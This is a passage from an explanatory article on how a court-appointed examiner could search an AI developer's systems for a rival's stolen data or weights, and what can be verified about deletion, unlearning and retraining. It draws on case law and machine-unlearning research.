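Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) says that most such protocols copy the rules for reviewing source code. They typically admit only people cleared for the most confidential material in the case, and may also require a non-disclosure agreement. Reviewers can usually take notes and request printouts. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes another order, in which the court let OpenAI keep secret the size and technical specifications of a dataset called English Colang. The court also told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal to protect the data from hackers.

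These rooms would suit the last stage of the examiner's work. If a program flags 300 documents as possible copies, someone from each side could read and argue about them there. However, an inspection room contains only what the developer puts in it. The authors wanted to know what was in data that OpenAI had agreed to show them, but this examiner has to find out whether the developer has left something out.

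The examiner needs to search the live systems, using an account with read-only access to everything. If the developer's engineers ran the search, they could leave out a storage account by mistake or on purpose. To limit how much information leaves the developer's premises, the examiner could run approved programs on the developer's own machines and take away only the scores and the names of matching files.

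The rival's reference set needs protection too. A fingerprint of the model is much safer to hand over than another complete copy. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints are about 1.5 megabytes each, far too small to rebuild a model from. For the text, the rival could supply MinHash signatures of short passages and reveal the passages only when a signature matched.

Fingerprints also save time. Reading 50 petabytes in full at 10 gigabytes a second would take about 58 days. Bin Adil and Aamir's sampling method requires reading roughly 600 megabytes of an 80-layer model of this size, so the examiner could sample 5,000 such models in about five minutes at the same speed. The text search would take much longer because it has to read every document.

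The slow part of searching for weights is deciding which files contain them. None of these tests can distinguish an encrypted archive from random data, and someone can split a model into thousands of small files with meaningless names. The examiner would have to list every large body of data that nobody can explain and ask the developer for the keys.

Searching an AI developer's systems takes someone who understands checkpoint formats, tokenisers and cloud storage as well as evidence. Few forensic examiners are likely to have all of these skills, and many of the engineers who have them work for AI companies that compete with one side or the other. The court could appoint a forensic firm and let it hire an academic specialist. The order would bar the specialist from working for either company for a year or two, and the specialist might reasonably want to be paid extra for that.

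## When the stolen material has been trained into a model

The examiner may remove every copy of the rival's text and weights from the developer's systems, but that doesn't change any model the developer has already used them to train. What "destroyed" should mean for such a model depends on what the developer took.

### Data, code and answers

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each batch of examples, and the finished model runs on those weights without consulting the examples, so deleting stolen training data afterward doesn't change the model. Suppose a company obtains a rival's price list of 90, 100 and 110 and sets its own price at the average, 100. In this example, the model is that single number. If an examiner shreds the list, the company still charges 100. To undo the effect of the theft, it would have to discard the 100 and set a price without the list. For a language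 model, the equivalent is to destroy the trained weights, every checkpoint saved after training on the stolen text began, and every later model built from them. The developer could keep earlier checkpoints and resume training from there.

*Stolen code or methods.* A training program controls things like the order of the training data and how much each step changes the weights. The weights contain no copy of the program, so the developer could delete the stolen code, have a clean-room team write a replacement, and keep the model. An order covering everything "derived from" the code might include the model too, which would be harsh if the stolen part was a routine for loading files. Often the developer's main gain is time. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act lets a judge extend an injunction to eliminate a commercial advantage, so a six-month pause could cancel a six-month lead even if nobody can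 find a trace of the code.

A developer can have the stolen model answer millions of questions and then train a new model to imitate the answers, which engineers call *distillation*. Destruction would then have to cover the stolen model, the saved answers and the new model. Comparing the two models' weights does not reveal this kind of training, so the best evidence may be the script that generated the answers or the logs of the machines that ran the stolen model.

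### Why the examiner can't compare the two directly

The expert in *Cisco v. Huawei* could compare two routines side by side and see the same comments and spacing. With a trained model, the examiner has to compare the stolen text with billions of numbers, called weights. A 140-gigabyte model is about a seventieth the size of a 10-terabyte text collection, so it can't contain the whole collection word for word. During training, each document changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and later documents change the same weights again, so no group of weights belongs to one document.

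An examiner can still test the model's output. If the model completes a secret report word for word, and the report was never public, that is strong evidence that the report was in the training data. A model that fails to complete the report may still have been trained on it, because models can reproduce only some of their training data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) points out that statistical tests for particular records give a score, not a proof. The expert who reviewed Uber's software could examine what each function did, but nobody can divide a language model's weights into functions to examine.

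Beck Reed Riden argues that it may be impossible to prove that a stolen file shaped a large model, at least without deep access to the developer's systems. The firm quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in May 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Interpretability is the problem of explaining how a model arrives at its output. If developers can't explain that, an outsider would struggle to show that a particular file gave a model a particular ability.

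The argument is strongest before the owner has seen the developer's records. Once the owner has them, a training log that lists the stolen file may be enough, as under the order against Brown. How the file improved the model still matters when a judge sets damages or decides whether to order the destruction of a model worth far more than the file.

### WeRide v. Huang: arguing from speed

An owner who doesn't yet have those records can argue from what the defendant achieved. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the self-driving car company WeRide sued its former head of hardware, Kun Huang, and two closely linked competitors, ZZX and AllRide. Huang had copied 1,192 files to a USB device six days before his last day in August 2018, and he had also erased his company MacBook. He pointed out that WeRide's analysis had found none of its listed trade secrets on the device.

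Ten weeks after Huang left, ZZX showed a video of its car at a recruiting event. The car drove with nobody in the driver's seat, stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes to pass slower vehicles. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed these abilities independently in ten weeks, even with a fully equipped research staff already in place. The competitors had also mounted their radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did. The expert called this an unusual position with no inherent benefit, and said WeRide's perception code would be useful only with the radar there.

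ZZX and AllRide replied that they might have started as much as 19 weeks before the event. They presumably knew when they had started but offered no evidence of it, and Judge Edward Davila was not persuaded. He barred Huang and both companies from using WeRide's confidential information and from destroying related evidence, including their own source code. He also let each side examine the other's code, which gave WeRide, whose argument had been circumstantial, access to the direct evidence it lacked.

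According to Winston & Strawn's *Evidence Spoliation by Autonomous Car Startup Results in Sanctions*, AllRide then destroyed internal emails that were part of that evidence, including weekly engineering reports that the court thought would have offered "critical insight". WeRide also presented forensic evidence that AllRide had altered its source code in breach of the injunction. The court ordered default against AllRide, Huang and WeRide's former chief executive, Jing Wang, and made them pay sanctions.

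Speed of development would be weaker evidence against the developer of a language model. As Beck Reed Riden acknowledges, AI companies constantly release products with new abilities, and a sudden improvement may come from honest research. An expert would need a credible estimate of how long that research normally takes, and better coding tools can make such an estimate obsolete within months. Unusual speed also would not show whether the developer had taken data, code or a whole model. It cannot help verify a deletion, because destroying the stolen material does not change the company's history of fast progress.

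### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Much of the research is motivated by privacy law, especially the European right to have personal data erased, but a court could in principle order the unlearning of stolen text too.

*Exact* unlearning, which means retraining the model from scratch without the data, can be feasible in a large lawsuit. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls it infeasible for large language models, which may be right for a single user's request but is too pessimistic here. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens (roughly 10 terabytes), therefore needs about 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips that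 each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about a month. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, retraining would cost about $2.2 million, a small fraction of the nearly $40 million that a jury awarded Qorvo. Retraining the largest models would cost far more.

A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by planning ahead. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called SISA, which splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. With 20 parts, a developer can remove one document by retraining only one of the 20 models. If the stolen documents are spread over all 20 parts, the developer has to retrain every model.

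*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the weights the developer already has. Some methods train the model to make the unwanted answers less probable, while others disrupt the internal signals that the unwanted text produces. This is much cheaper, but the results are patchy. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven methods on a standard benchmark about fictional authors. They asked whether each method:

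- made the model forget the chosen material;
- preserved the rest of its knowledge;
- avoided revealing, through odd answers, what the developer had removed;
- left the developer with evidence that the removal had happened.

No method passed all four tests. Ten of the eleven failed to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge, and three left inadequate evidence.

The evidence compares the probabilities that the original and changed models give to the same answer. Suppose the original model gave the next word of a disputed answer a probability of 50%, and the changed model gives it 5%. The gap is the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.05, or about 2.3. Tiwary and colleagues average this gap over all the words of an answer. If the gaps are clearly larger for the disputed answers than for the answers the model was meant to keep, the developer can show that the change affected the answers it was meant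 to affect. But the developer does the calculation, using two models that only it holds. An examiner would have to run both models independently.

Tiwary and colleagues also propose an improvement that raises the scores, but it would be a poor way to obey a destruction order because it keeps the original model in use. That model drafts each answer, and the method rejects drafts that contain the disputed material. This may satisfy someone who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating personal details, but a rival whose text the original model was trained on would probably object that the developer was still running it.

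### Whether an outsider can verify unlearning

A model can stop giving certain answers and still retain what it learned. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* warns that tests of a model's outputs typically miss information that remains in its internal signals.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, test for unlearning by feeding the same examples to the original and the changed model and comparing the signals that pass between the layers. They use four measures: which units respond most strongly, how far the overall pattern has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are still the same examples, and how well it still fits in with similar examples. They take the same measurements for examples that the model was supposed to keep. The check accepts that unlearning took place if at least two measures show a clearly larger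 change for the examples the model was supposed to forget than chance would produce.

The check was right 98.9% of the time when the model had to forget a whole category of images, and 94.9% of the time for individual images, or about one wrong verdict in 20. Those are good results, but they come from image classifiers, which are far smaller than large language models. The check also needs the original model for comparison, so a sealed copy, like the one the expert kept in *Gallagher*, must be preserved until the check is over. The examiner should also confirm by hash value that the model submitted for testing is the one the developer's customers use.

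Thudi and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that different data can produce nearly the same training step. The price list of 90, 100 and 110 had an average of 100, but so does a list of 80, 100 and 120. Someone who sees only the final price can't tell which list the company used. Neural networks also learn from averages. At each step, the training program calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. If the changes have variance σ², the average over *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*, so large batches drawn from similar data tend to produce nearly the same step. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found that a batch of 1,000 different images could reproduce a step to within about 0.000001.

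Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the saved checkpoints can prove which data a developer used, so an auditor has to examine the process that produced the model. They and Zhou and colleagues both show that a dishonest developer can pass some checks of records or outputs without changing the model.

Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that a recorded training step often does identify its data. They proved that under certain conditions, which an examiner can check efficiently on a real checkpoint, no other set of examples could have produced that exact step. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. In the announcement of a talk on the work, Baluta described the test as a provable answer for courts resolving disputes over training data.

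The proof requires an exact match, but an examiner may not be able to insist on one, as Suliman, Halimi and colleagues explain in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Computers round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and different chips and software use different orders. Without the developer's original equipment, the examiner has to tolerate some error. Suliman and colleagues measured these rounding errors and found that they were often several orders of magnitude smaller than the errors from substituted data, so a tight limit would catch the substitutions they studied. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows theoretically that randomly chosen data has a vanishingly small chance of reproducing a given step.

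These replies make a developer's records more useful, but they do not refute the claim about final weights. Baluta's test needs a checkpoint and the batch that followed it, so complete training logs may support a claim of clean retraining. If a developer kept only the finished model, the examiner has no training step to check.

A developer could also prove what data it used during training. Sharma imagines a bank that suspects a lender of training a credit model on stolen customer records, but would have to disclose those records to prove it. In Sharma's protocol, before training, the bank and the lender each publish a cryptographic commitment that fixes their data without revealing it. The lender then proves that it carried out each step correctly, and an auditor learns which training records belong to the bank. In tests, the protocol identified all of the bank's records and made no false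 matches.

The method is far from ready for large models. Sharma tested models with at most 23 input features, and proving each training step took up to about three seconds. The method also assumes, but does not yet prove, that the lender's two sets of commitments describe the same data. The biggest obstacle is that the lender has to take part from the beginning, which a thief is unlikely to do.

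### Cambridge Analytica

The best-documented attempt to clean up both data and the models made from it involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy within the British company SCL. The ICO (2020), the UK's data protection regulator, described the case in its final account to Parliament. In 2014, SCL contracted to buy data that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had harvested from Facebook. Kogan's quiz app collected information about its users and their Facebook friends.

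SCL matched the data on about 30 million American voters with records it already had. It then used machine learning to predict people's party loyalties and other traits, and applied the resulting scores to everyone in its database. Deleting Kogan's files would have left those scores in place.

SCL's staff searched its servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. On about April 3, 2017, SCL's director, Alexander Nix, signed a certificate telling Facebook that the company had accounted for all the data and "permanently deleted and destroyed" it. The ICO established that, at around the same time, employees were running scripts to delete more data from backups and linked databases, including one called "kogan_import", so the keyword search had evidently missed a good deal. In internal emails, employees tried to work out whether they had deleted the data and its derivatives, and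 showed some confusion about how well the deletion had worked. The passage of the certificate that the ICO quotes doesn't mention scores or models.

In March 2018, after the affair became a public scandal, Facebook hired Stroz Friedberg to do a forensic audit of Cambridge Analytica. Stroz would have been a party expert, working for a company that was itself under investigation. Stroz's staff were already at Cambridge Analytica's London office when the ICO, which was seeking a warrant for its own search, asked them to stand down, and they did. The request was sensible because a private audit could have disturbed evidence before the regulator secured it. The ICO's final account doesn't mention the audit and relies on the ICO's own investigation.

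That investigation reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. Some of the devices were encrypted or damaged. The ICO found data that seemed to come from Kogan or SCL in various places, including personal Gmail accounts, and evidence that people had shared it with another company and with the universities of Cambridge and Toronto. Even wiping SCL's servers completely would have left those copies in place. The ICO required the people and organisations it contacted to certify that they had deleted what they held, which again meant relying on certificates.

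The ICO was in a stronger position with the equipment in its custody. Before returning it to SCL's administrators, the ICO ensured where necessary that "any data, models and derivatives" were safely destroyed. Nobody had to remove the data's influence from a model, because SCL had stopped trading and no customers depended on its models. A developer whose main product runs on the disputed model would resist its destruction much more strongly.

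Even with the servers, the emails and witness interviews, the ICO could not determine whether SCL had used specific data from Kogan in any specific part of a campaign. SCL's models were mostly standard ones built with free software, so poor records can make use hard to prove even without the size and obscurity of modern language models.

### What an examiner could sign

An examiner can responsibly sign three kinds of statement about a case like this, provided each one is limited to what the examiner did.

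| Subject | Possible wording | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Files | "I removed the listed files and models from the listed systems. A second search on this date found no match." | Search, removal and repeat search |
| Training | "I observed the training of this model, from random starting weights, on data I had searched for the plaintiff's material." | Control of the data and supervision of the whole run |
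| Behaviour | "In these tests on this date, the model reproduced none of the plaintiff's passages." | An agreed set of tests on the model in use |

The statement about files can also cover the trained model. If the developer's records show which models it trained on the stolen text, the examiner can delete those models like any other files. Destroying a model is drastic, but it lets examiners avoid an unsettled scientific question and rely on a search they already know how to do.

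To sign the statement about training, the examiner needs to be present before the run begins. Starting from the old weights would carry over the effects of earlier training, so the examiner has to see the program create new random ones. The training data must also exclude answers generated by the stolen model, even if they contain none of the rival's own text. At the end, the examiner records the hash value of the finished weights and compares it with that of the model the developer puts into service. The statement would still not cover a training method that an engineer remembered from the stolen code. Someone would also have to review the training program to check for that.

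The statement about behaviour is the easiest to obtain and to misread. If the examiner draws 5,000 test prompts at random from an agreed collection and the model reproduces none of the stolen material, the true rate of reproduction for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.06%, with 95% confidence. This figure does not cover other kinds of prompt, or what the model learned but cannot reproduce. An examiner with access to the original model could add the results of an internal comparison like Zhou and colleagues', along with its known error rate.

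A developer may want the examiner to certify that an existing model contains nothing derived from the rival's material. No current test of a large language model's weights or outputs would justify that certification. The examiner could offer to supervise retraining instead, and the judge would decide whether the extra assurance is worth the cost and who should pay.
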